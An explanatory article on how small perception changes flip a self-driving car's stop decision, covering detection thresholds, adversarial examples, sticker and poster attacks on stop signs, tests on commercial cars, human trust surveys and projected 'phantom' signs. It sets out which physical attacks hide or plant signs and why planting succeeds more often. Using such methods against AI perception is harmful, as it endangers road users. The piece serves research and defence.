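# Why small differences in perception change a self-driving car's decision to stop when they would not change a person's

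## How a person and a driving system each decide to stop

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Some of these cars need a person at the wheel who watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Others, such as Waymo's robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Both kinds have a *driving system*, the hardware and software that perceive the road and control the car. This system has to decide whether to stop or keep going, as human drivers do many times on every trip.

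People and driving systems mostly agree about when to stop. They disagree when a change in the scene that a person would miss or dismiss reverses the car's decision. A *decision flip* is such a reversal, from stop to go or from go to stop, and the change in the input that causes it is a *perturbation*. A perturbation may be deliberate, like stickers on a stop sign, or natural, like fog or a low sun. A flip to "go" can kill someone, and a flip to "stop" produces *phantom braking*, braking with no real hazard present, which can cause a rear-end collision.

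### The driving system's approach to a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to model a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph on a straight road. They first calculate the car's stopping distance, which is the distance it covers before the brakes come on plus the distance it covers while braking. At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres every second. With a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt, their formula gives a stopping distance of a little under 26 metres, and on wet asphalt about 51. The system has to recognise the sign while the car is still at least that far away, so 13 metres is too late on either surface.

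Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the usual role of each sensor in a driving system. Lidar times laser pulses to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a post, but the system needs a camera to read the word on it. Waymo also uses a detailed stored map as another input, so the system may have a record of a permanent sign before the camera picks it up. The map doesn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks or the arm that swings out from a school bus.

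The *perception module* then turns the sensor data into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds. For camera images, it relies mainly on a detector, a trained network that draws boxes on the image and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is on the network's own scale, so 0.8 does not guarantee that the detector is right eight times in ten. Engineers pick a threshold, and the software discards every detection below it. Lowering the threshold lets through more false detections, while raising it discards more real objects. Vassilev and colleagues ran five off-the-shelf detectors, discarded individual scores below 0.20, and counted the sign as reliably detected only if the average of the five reached 0.75. They chose these values for this one manoeuvre and do not offer them as a general safety standard.

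Detectors miss objects in some frames, so the system also keeps a *track*, a record of one object's positions over time, which it uses to predict where the object will go next. The track lets the system keep following an object through a few missed frames, and how many depends on the design. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker keeps the car through eight consecutive misses and drops it after the ninth. Five further misses then lead to a crash.

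The *planner* then uses the output of perception to choose the car's path and speed. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) uses a braking controller simple enough to follow by hand. The controller works out where each detected object is on the road, keeps those that overlap a 2.4-metre-wide corridor in front of the car, and calculates how hard the car must brake to stop two metres behind the most pressing one. It uses that figure to choose one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. For a stop sign, the planner does a similar calculation using a stopping line instead of an obstacle. The brakes then carry out the command.

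### What a threshold does

Suppose the average score for the sign is 0.76 and the threshold is 0.75. The sign goes on the object list, and the car stops. If a patch of shade lowers the score to 0.74, a design like this one leaves the sign off the list, so the planner receives no stop sign and the car does not stop for it. A small change in the input reverses the action because the threshold has only two outputs and the score was close to it. Many designers soften this effect by passing scores on to the planner or by averaging over several frames, but the system must still convert a graded quantity into braking or no braking at some point.

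In simulated approaches in clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the average score passed the 0.75 threshold well before the stopping distance, which Vassilev and colleagues set at 25.55 metres, and kept rising. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, the score was still near zero at that distance and stayed above the threshold only within 13.55 metres, about one second of driving. With the ambulance there at night in rain, the score climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and reached 0.75 at around 12.55 metres. Such a dip matters even if the score is rising overall, because a planner that has begun to brake may release the brakes. A person would probably also see the sign late behind an ambulance, so these runs are not clear examples of a difference that changes only the car's decision, but they do show how a late or unsteady score makes the car's stop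 late or unsteady.

Small differences in perception do not always change a driving system's braking decision. Pham Cong and Luong ran one detector on the same 3,376 frames of recorded driving at two image resolutions, and the braking result changed in only 273 of them, about 8 per cent. In the rest, any differences in detection did not change the command in a way that mattered. Among the 273, better detection did not always lead to better braking. In one frame, the detector correctly identified a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one. But the software, which estimated position from the image alone, wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and commanded hard braking.

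### End-to-end models

Some companies have replaced the hand-designed object list with an *end-to-end model*, a single trained network that goes from sensor data to driving actions and learns whatever intermediate quantities help. Its records may not contain an entry such as "stop sign, 0.74", so engineers may have no obvious place to look when the car fails to stop. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes this trade-off. Engineers can trace an error to its origin in a system with separate modules, but errors pass downstream and accumulate. Training a single network can tune every part towards good driving, but the result is harder to explain.

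The industry has not settled whether driving systems should be purely end-to-end. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi on the end-to-end side, while Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its own design is intermediate. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into both explicit objects and learned numerical summaries, another generates candidate paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the fusion component as breaking a scene into dozens of objects, from pedestrians to fire hydrants. The final check helps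 more with a missed stop sign if it has another source of information about the sign, such as the map.

A driving system that uses an end-to-end model instead of an object list can still flip between stopping and not stopping. The model can output a smooth range of braking, but small changes in its input can also change that output sharply, even without a visible threshold.

### The person's approach to the same sign

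A human driver can recognize a stop sign from half an octagon behind a branch, or from a faded red shape at the right height on the right side of the road. If the sign is too far away to read, the driver has usually already guessed what it is from the side road, the painted line, and the brake lights of the car ahead. Each clue is weak, but the clues come from different places, so a driver who loses one, as when graffiti covers part of the sign, can still use the others.

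People also know that a stop sign is there because traffic crosses at that point. A driver who understands this will slow down at a blind junction where the sign has fallen over, and will not stop for a stop sign in the back of a lorry. This knowledge applies even to situations the driver has never met. When the evidence is poor, a person can also lift off the accelerator and look again, delaying the decision whether to stop until they have more evidence.

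Human drivers still fail often and badly, most obviously when they are distracted. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 30 mph travels 27 metres, more than the whole dry stopping distance worked out above. Tiredness and alcohol cause similar failures even when drivers keep their eyes on the road. Drivers also sometimes look straight at something without taking it in. A driver may turn towards an oncoming motorcycle, have a clear view of it, and still pull out. Crash investigators say such drivers "looked but failed to see". Psychologists call the general effect *inattentional blindness*, in which a person whose attention is on one thing misses another in full view.

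Expectation helps a driver recognise a half-hidden stop sign, but the same expectation can make someone who has crossed a junction for ten years miss a sign that went up last week. Knowing what a stop sign is for lets people improvise sensibly, but it also lets them roll through at three in the morning because nobody is coming. People also have thresholds of a sort. At an amber light, being a few metres closer or farther away can decide whether the same driver brakes or accelerates.

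Reaction time does not clearly distinguish human drivers from driving systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers and averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated test cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, with delays of up to 8 seconds when the automation disengages. The two do make different kinds of mistakes. Distraction makes people miss large, obvious things. Driving systems don't have that problem, but they can fail to detect an object in plain view because of a change that a driver would consider trivial. Even if a person would have stopped at a particular altered sign, that is little evidence of which is the safer driver over a year.

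### A worked example of a flip

Arithmetic mostly explains why a tiny change can move a score so far. In an invented example, an image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A very simple system multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and stops the car if the score is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and they average 0.001 in size. For this image the score is +1.2, so the car stops.

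Now shift every value by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Choose the direction for each value separately: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Every shift now pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5

The score drops from +1.2 to −0.3 and the car drives on. A person comparing the two pictures would struggle to find a difference. Even a shift of 0.008 would have been enough to change the car's decision.

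If the shifts have random directions instead, their effects on the score nearly cancel. With weights of similar size, the typical change in the score is 0.01 × 0.001 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.004. Each pixel has changed by as much as before, but the score has barely moved. Carefully arranged shifts of the same size move the score nearly four hundred times as far, which is why a system can tolerate camera noise but still change its decision when the shifts are arranged.

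In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated how much a small shift in every input can change a linear model's output. The change equals the size of the shift times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so a shift too small for a person to notice can change the output greatly when there are many inputs. An input deliberately altered in this worst-case way is called an *adversarial example*. In their simplest demonstration, a linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 per cent error rate, and worst-case shifts raised the error to 99 per cent on digits that people can still read. Training a network with random noise left its error on adversarial examples between 86 and 90 per cent, about the same as before. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

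The toy example omits much of what happens on a real road. Someone at the roadside cannot adjust every pixel in the car's camera image. They can at most alter the surface of the sign, which appears at changing distances and angles as the car approaches. The tracker, the map and the other sensors can also keep a wrong score in one frame from affecting the car's decision. Natural perturbations such as fog are neither deliberate attacks nor random noise. Fog shifts whole regions of the image together, and those shifts may not cancel. In the simulated stop-sign approaches, fog and low light had the most harmful effects.

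The effect also depends on the starting score. At +5, the same perturbation would not have changed the decision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for linear models, adversarial examples exist when the input is further from the true boundary between classes than from the model's boundary. If a person's judgement is treated as the truth, this is close to a definition of a decision flip, because the picture is near the model's boundary but still far from anything a person would call "no stop sign".

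### Why trained networks are this sensitive

Real detectors are not linear sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the example still applies to them. Designers build modern networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because this makes the networks easier to train. On their account, the weakness is a side effect of that choice, since near-linear behaviour over a great many inputs is enough to produce it.

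Two papers weaken this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested its central assumption of linearity and found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of an image, with more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear models are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many small shifts can still add up to a large one, but this probably does not fully explain how deep networks fail.

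The main alternative explanation places the cause in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see or would never use. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network learns these patterns along with the ones people use. Disturbing them changes the network's answer because it relies on them as valid evidence for the label.

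The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. Each ordinary picture was given a new label and a slight perturbation that made an existing network assign it that label. The new label was then recorded as correct, so a picture that a person sees as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on unaltered ones. It can only have learned from patterns hidden in the perturbations, so those patterns must carry real information. Networks trained on similar data learn the same hidden patterns, which also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

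Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this covers every case, and recent work suggests that it does not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates perturbations that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots peculiar to one trained copy of a network. The researchers tell them apart by training more copies from different random starting points and checking whether the perturbation also changes their output. Many of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers built perturbations that would not carry over to other copies, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the images, about 86 per cent returned to the correct label. Images perturbed by a standard attack kept their wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

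If that carried over to the road, many bugs would disappear within a few frames as the car moved, and the flips that lasted long enough to affect braking would mostly involve predictive patterns. This is a guess, because Crawford and colleagues used small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, not video of stop signs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a newer explanation, which starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has independent dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. A perturbation can then slightly change many unrelated features whose overlaps add up on one target, and the error grows from layer to layer. The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) indicate that such overlap is enough to cause the weakness, but not that it is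 necessary. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list many tasks at risk besides reading signs, including vehicle detection, lane marking, lidar perception and predicting other road users' paths.

### Trust and explanation

These differences make it hard for people to judge when to rely on a driving system. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. It requires a decent *mental model*, a working idea of what the system perceives and why it acts. Most people build theirs by analogy with human drivers, which can lead them to trust the system too much or too little. A passenger who has watched the car stop smoothly at a sign at night in the rain will assume that a sign in sunshine is easier still. That is true for people and usually true for cars, but it doesn't hold for a sign that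 someone has altered. A passenger who has experienced a hard stop for no apparent reason may lose trust in a system that does nearly everything else very well.

Explanations are the obvious remedy, but passengers can easily confuse two kinds. A *faithful explanation* gives the actual cause of the decision. A *plausible explanation* sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the earlier example, the software mistakenly placed a bus in the car's path. If a screen had displayed "braking for a bus", a passenger who could see a bus would have been satisfied but would have learned nothing about the position error that caused the braking.

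One way to test an explanation is to change the scene and see whether the decision changes. A *counterfactual explanation* states or shows a small change that would have changed the decision. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which deleting a pedestrian from the image turns a model's "Stop" into "Go", which is good evidence that the pedestrian was the reason. Deleting the bus would also cancel the braking, but only moving it sideways to its true position would expose the mistake.

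A change in the car's decision is harder to explain when it depends on patterns that people don't find meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues point out that methods which explain a network only in terms meaningful to people hide the other patterns it used. They conclude that explanations both faithful to the network and meaningful to people require changing how the network learns, and cannot come from a tool added after training.

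## Stop signs altered with stickers, and what drivers expect the car to see

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether stickers on a road sign could make a neural network misread it. They attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign, photographed it in a laboratory setting and filmed it from a moving vehicle. A person would see a vandalised stop sign, but the target network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all of the laboratory pictures and 84.8 per cent of the video frames. The work appeared at a computer vision conference in 2018, and researchers still use the stickered stop sign as a standard example.

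### What the laboratory result covered

The networks in that experiment did a simpler job than a car's perception module. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a set of summary slides on the work, lists two networks that read road signs. One was 91 per cent accurate on LISA, a collection of American signs, and the other was 95 per cent accurate on GTSRB, a German collection. The first network therefore misread about one sign in eleven even without stickers. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, that network chose among 17 classes of American road sign, so it had to label any picture as one of them.

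Both networks were *classifiers*, which choose a label for a picture. A car mainly uses a detector, which also has to find the sign in a street scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues soon showed that the stickered signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and several of the same colleagues then used both posters and stickers to alter signs specifically to defeat a detector, and other researchers have since tried that later version on cars.

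*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes digital attempts, on the same two collections, to make classifiers label speed limit signs as the lowest or highest limit and stop signs as speed limits. The stop signs were the most difficult, probably because they look so unlike speed limit signs. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of up to 90 per cent. Like earlier laboratory studies, it used sign classifiers and printed signs.

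These experiments show that a small alteration to a stop sign can change the label it receives. They did not include a planner or brakes, so they could not show whether a car would drive through the junction.

### Tests on cars already on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States by driving them past altered signs. The cars had *traffic sign recognition*, a driver-assistance function that reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. One model could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both.

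The team reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector, including the later one from Eykholt's group. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues used signs designed against two public networks and checked whether they also worked on the cars. Three methods, two networks and five pairings of a car with a sign it could read gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons.

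The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. They also displayed the altered signs every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, they displayed the altered sign in none of the three runs. The attacks therefore had an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for unfamiliar networks.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that could read both stop signs and speed limit signs. That car read all the altered speed limit signs correctly. Results on public networks were a poor guide to what would happen on any particular car. One of the two successes came from the method with the lowest published carry-over rate, 18.9 per cent. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four models, although it had earlier succeeded against an unidentified commercial car.

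With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked 63 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in twenty. But all 84 runs in the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, so most of these attacks are very unlikely to work usually. Wang and colleagues explain that thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the daylight would have changed completely in that time.

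Their estimate of how widely the results apply is less reliable. They say the tests represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they count every car sold by five brands, although they tested models from only four, and they assume that one model is typical of its whole brand.

The tests also measured what appeared on a display, not braking. If the driver is responsible for stopping, a stop sign missing from the display means the driver doesn't get a reminder. A driving system that stops by itself might also find the sign on its stored map, but no map would have shown the temporary signs on the roof.

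One car missed two stop signs that look obvious to a person, and nobody outside the manufacturer can say why. Wang and colleagues suggest that its designers may have been trying to reduce false alarms, or that the car may use an older network, but they could not inspect it. They reported the problem to the manufacturer. To protect the companies, they listed five models, said they had tested four of them, and did not say which one failed. An owner of one of the five therefore cannot tell from the paper whether the result applies to their car.

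### Why one detection can be enough

The low success rate may partly come from what the cars do after they detect a sign. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. In three of the four models, the display behaved as if the sign were still there. The software had stored the sign's type and position until the car passed that position. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object after less than three seconds without a new detection.

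Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization*. It makes a real sign hard to hide, because the detector has to miss the sign every time a detection could enter the memory. Planting a false sign becomes easier, since one wrong detection is enough.

Suppose that an approach contains ten such moments, and treat them as independent. If the stickers hide the sign with a probability of 0.9 at each moment, the chance that they hide it for the whole approach is

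0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now suppose that a false sign has only a 0.1 chance of registering at each moment. The chance that it registers at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

To hide a stop sign, stickers must work at every moment of the approach, while a false sign needs to appear only once. Over ten moments, stickers that work nine times out of ten hide the sign on only 35 per cent of approaches, and a false sign that fails nine times out of ten appears on 65 per cent. If both have the same success rate at each moment, the false sign is always at least as easy to achieve. With five moments and a rate of 0.5 for both, hiding succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and a false sign about 97 per cent.

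The number of moments is the length of the approach divided by the distance the car travels while the system registers a sign. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so there are ten moments if the system takes 0.22 seconds to register a sign. The parked-car tests showed only that one second is long enough. If the system needs the full second, there are about two moments and the stickers in the example succeed 79 per cent of the time. If it needs only one camera frame, at 20 frames a second, there are about 45 moments and the stickers succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

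At 5 mph a car takes six times as long to approach the sign as it does at 30 mph, so the detector has six times as many chances to find it. The car park tests may therefore have made hiding a sign from the detector look harder than it would be on a road.

The moments are not really independent, since consecutive frames show almost the same picture and a detector that misses a sign in one will often miss it in the next. This brings the chance of hiding a sign closer to the success rate at a single moment, and it makes a false sign less likely to get through. The two successful attacks suggest that something like this happened, because the car they fooled has spatial memory. To stay hidden for three runs of ten moments each, a sign has to go undetected at all thirty moments. With a 0.9 chance of going undetected at each moment and full independence, that would happen only about 4 per cent of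 the time. Either those two signs were almost invisible to that car's detector, or its misses came in long streaks.

Spatial memory also does not explain which cars read the altered stop signs. The one car without it displayed all six, and the car that missed two has spatial memory. This is partly because Wang and colleagues counted a sign as read if the car displayed it before passing it, so even a car with no memory had many chances to detect it. Differences between the manufacturers' networks probably matter at least as much as memory does.

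### A sign detected too late

Wang and colleagues also tested the three methods outdoors on public detectors, each against the type of network it was designed to defeat. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the altered stop sign. RP2 is the method from Eykholt's group, and SIB and FTE are the other two. The last row gives the calculated chance of hiding the sign throughout the car's approach, averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and a range of times to register a sign.

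| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Whole approach | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

Earlier papers mostly reported averages over frames, like those in the second-last row. An average doesn't show the stretches of road where the attack is weak, and one such stretch is enough for a car with spatial memory to register the sign. FTE, for example, hides the sign well at under 5 metres, but the detector finds it in almost every frame between 15 and 20 metres.

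For a decision about stopping, the last row is too favourable to the car because it counts a sign as registered even if the detector finds it only in the final few metres. At 30 mph on dry asphalt, the car needs almost 26 metres to stop, and RP2 hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres. A car that relied on this detector alone would usually register the sign and store it correctly, but would be too close to stop at the line without a faster reaction or harder braking. In the car park tests, late detection made almost no difference because a car at 5 mph can stop in a very short distance.

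The 2017 experiment became famous because the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues did not test this effect. The result of such a misreading would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, they expect the driver might see the right and wrong signs on the display, together or alternately.

### False signs on commercial cars

By the same calculation, attacks that create a false sign should succeed much more often than attacks that hide a real one. SIB's hiding version succeeds about three times as often as its false-sign version in individual frames on the network it was designed against. Over a whole approach, however, the calculated success rates are 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for the false sign. On networks it was not designed against, they are 12.4 and 64.2 per cent.

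A year later, some of the same researchers drove two commercial cars past pictures that neural networks classify as road signs but most people do not (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They made ten runs in each set-up and cleared the car's memory after every run. In 97 per cent of the runs, the car's display showed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing.

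This fits the prediction, but memory may not be the only reason. The new pictures also worked far better than older ones on networks they had not been designed for. In digital tests on eight detectors, they succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17.0 per cent for SIB's false signs. The cars again only displayed the signs. Ma and colleagues tested stopping in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials and pictures from earlier methods never did. The detector picked up the new picture from 30 metres but SIB's only from about 15, which left too little time to affect the car's decision.

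Ma and colleagues also compared how people and detectors recognise a stop sign. They removed one feature at a time from the pictures and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. With the word "STOP" removed, people saw a stop sign in 19 per cent of the pictures and the detectors found one in 82 per cent. This exaggerates the everyday difference, because the researchers had made the pictures to trigger detectors. Still, people seem to rely heavily on the word, and a detector may register a stop sign without it, so a passenger might guess wrongly about a sudden stop.

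### What people think the car can read

Drivers who supervise a driving system need some idea of which signs it will miss. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, asked students about an ordinary stop sign and an altered one. The altered sign, made with a method from Eykholt and colleagues, looked as if it were covered by a multicoloured transparent film. The 205 participants in the analysis rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign and that "current AI technology" would classify it as one.

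Participants rated the original sign 4.96 and the altered sign 4.92 for themselves, and 4.50 and 4.15 for the AI. They expected the alteration to cause the AI more trouble than it caused them, but still thought the AI would probably cope. People who said they understood AI better did not rate the altered sign noticeably differently. People who placed more trust in AI for driving rated it higher.

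A larger study, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found even less distinction between altered and ordinary signs. It used two pictures of each of 11 types of road sign, with four versions of every picture: the original, one with an alteration that people can hardly see, one with an alteration that they can see easily, and one with its pixels scrambled. The 166 participants in the analysis rated all 88 resulting pictures on a seven-point scale, once for their own ability to read the sign and once for the AI's.

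With both sets of ratings combined, the originals averaged 6.16, the nearly invisible alterations 6.16 and the visible ones 6.15. Scrambled pictures averaged 2.54. Participants rated the AI slightly lower than themselves overall (5.18 versus 5.33), but the researchers found no evidence that the gap changed with the type of alteration. Participants appear to have judged whether the sign was readable and assumed the AI would read it about as well as they could.

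Participants also rated signs that they considered more important for safety as easier to read, both for themselves and for the AI. Garcia and colleagues point out that a sign's importance for safety does not change how computer vision treats it. Some participants may have imagined that the AI concentrates harder on a stop sign, as a careful driver would. But familiarity could produce the same ratings, since drivers see stop signs more often than, for example, roundabout signs.

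The format of the 2025 survey probably pushed the ratings up. Every statement named the sign that was actually in the picture, so a participant who agreed each time would score the AI highly. Participants gave low scores for scrambled pictures, so they were not agreeing with everything, but they may still have missed the subtler alterations. The survey took 55 minutes on average and mostly repeated the same question. Garcia and colleagues recruited 230 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 64 of them, including 34 who seemed to be using automated tools to answer. Neither this group nor the 2022 group, which came from a university research pool and had an average age of about 22, is a good sample of drivers.

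### Whether those expectations were wrong

Both studies conclude that people overestimate AI. For maliciously altered signs, they compare participants' answers with an assumed AI failure rate of 100 per cent, taken from earlier work, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. That work concerned particular classifiers, and even the network it targeted gave the intended wrong label in only 84.8 per cent of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The survey questions were about "current AI technology", which was deliberately left undefined, so a participant could have been thinking of a robotaxi, a dashboard display or a phone app.

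The commercial tests weaken the assumption further. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the cars read the altered signs in 28 of the 30 combinations, so someone who expected them to would usually have been right. The surveys used different signs, and nobody has shown how the same cars would respond to those. Still, an average of 4.15 out of 5 for the altered stop sign does not look like a serious overestimate of what such cars can do. It is hard to say what the correct rating would have been, because an agreement score is not a probability.

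People's trust may still be poorly calibrated. The participants seem to have reached a roughly reasonable answer by assuming that a sign they could read easily would be easy for the AI too. By the same assumption, they would have expected the car that missed two stop signs to read them, and they would not expect a detector to identify a sign in a picture where they see none. To calibrate their trust, people need some knowledge of the particular system, which they can't get from the sign's appearance or a general understanding of AI.

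### What drivers want the car to tell them

One remedy is for the car to tell people what it has detected. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed 100 car owners pictures of altered signs and road surfaces, then one of two short videos of simulated drives. In one, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and went past it. Of the 57 people who watched this video, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and 13 wrote that the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened. These groups overlap because the researchers could count one answer in several categories. Only three people mentioned tampering with the sign.

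The researchers then asked the 57 participants what the AI system should have told the driver to avoid the violation. Twenty wanted it to mention the stop sign and 19 wanted an alert. Only 11 asked for the reasons behind the car's decision, and eight wanted to hear about errors or uncertainty. These figures are hard to use as a design brief because 25 participants gave answers suggesting that they did not see why a driver would need to take over, even though the question had told them there was a violation.

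The second video, in which a deceptive patch on the road made the car swerve into a truck, led to much stronger demands. Of its 43 viewers, 79.1 per cent wanted an alert, 46.5 per cent wanted the reasons for the decision and 41.9 per cent wanted an explanation of the error. The two groups saw different failures, so the collision may not account for the whole difference. Still, people probably ask for an explanation mainly when they can see that something has gone wrong, and most people who watched the car pass the stop sign did not notice. Several viewers of the crash also came up with their own plausible explanation, that the patch was ice.

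The most common request in the stop-sign group was for a mention of the sign, which is close to what the cars in the commercial tests already provide. If a display reliably shows every stop sign the system has registered, a driver who sees a sign outside but no symbol on the display knows to brake. A symbol with no sign outside suggests that the system has made a false detection. The display doesn't show why either error happened. The driver also has to notice the mismatch in the second or two before the junction, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook.

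A warning that the system is having trouble with a sign would be easier to notice, and Zhang and colleagues found some demand for one. The system could give this warning for a half-hidden sign whose score fell just below the threshold, because it would have a doubtful detection to report, but not for a sign that the stickers had hidden completely. If the network confidently misread a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, the driver would see "45" and no warning.

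## Braking for images, lights and shadows

A driving system can also brake for something a person would dismiss. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, deliberately caused this error by showing pictures of people and road signs to two commercial driver-assistance systems. One was Tesla's Autopilot on a Model X, which they tested with two generations of the car's computer. The other was the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but cannot brake.

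The researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set at 18 mph. The dashboard displayed a pedestrian and the car slowed to 14 mph. A human driver might also hesitate at a figure on a dark road, but would probably soon see that it was a flat patch of light.

A very brief image was also enough to stop the car, as with the cars that store a sign after a single detection. The Tesla registered every projected stop sign that lasted longer than about 0.42 seconds. When a stop sign appeared for half a second in the corner of a video advertisement on a roadside-style screen, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The team's project page gives 125 milliseconds for this test, but that figure probably belongs to the Mobileye, since Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla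 and an eighth of a second for the Mobileye.

A driver watching the road has little reason to notice half a second of an advertisement. A news report reposted by Machine Learning Times includes the prediction that "somebody's car will just react, and they won't understand why". The image also leaves no trace at the roadside, so an investigator could learn the cause only if the car had kept its camera footage.

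Nassi and colleagues trace the error to training. A detector learns the outlines, edges and colours of real pedestrians and signs, and its training pictures contain no projections labelled as fake. Training doesn't fully explain the braking, because the Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had no solid pedestrian to detect. The researchers think Tesla probably followed a "better safe than sorky" policy, in which a camera detection is enough to make the car brake even if the other sensors detect nothing. They could not inspect Tesla's software to confirm this.

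### Checking whether an object is real

Their proposed remedy is a second check on each sign that the detector finds, using the camera image alone. Four small networks each look at one cue:

- **Context:** whether a sign belongs in that place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has an odd texture, such as bricks or leaves showing through it.
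- **Light:** whether the sign is brighter than a real one would be.
- **Depth:** how parts of the scene shift between frames as the car moves. Nearby things shift more than distant ones, while everything in a flat picture shifts together.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. In Nassi and colleagues' tests on recorded images, the combined system caught 99.4 per cent of the fake signs without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 per cent.

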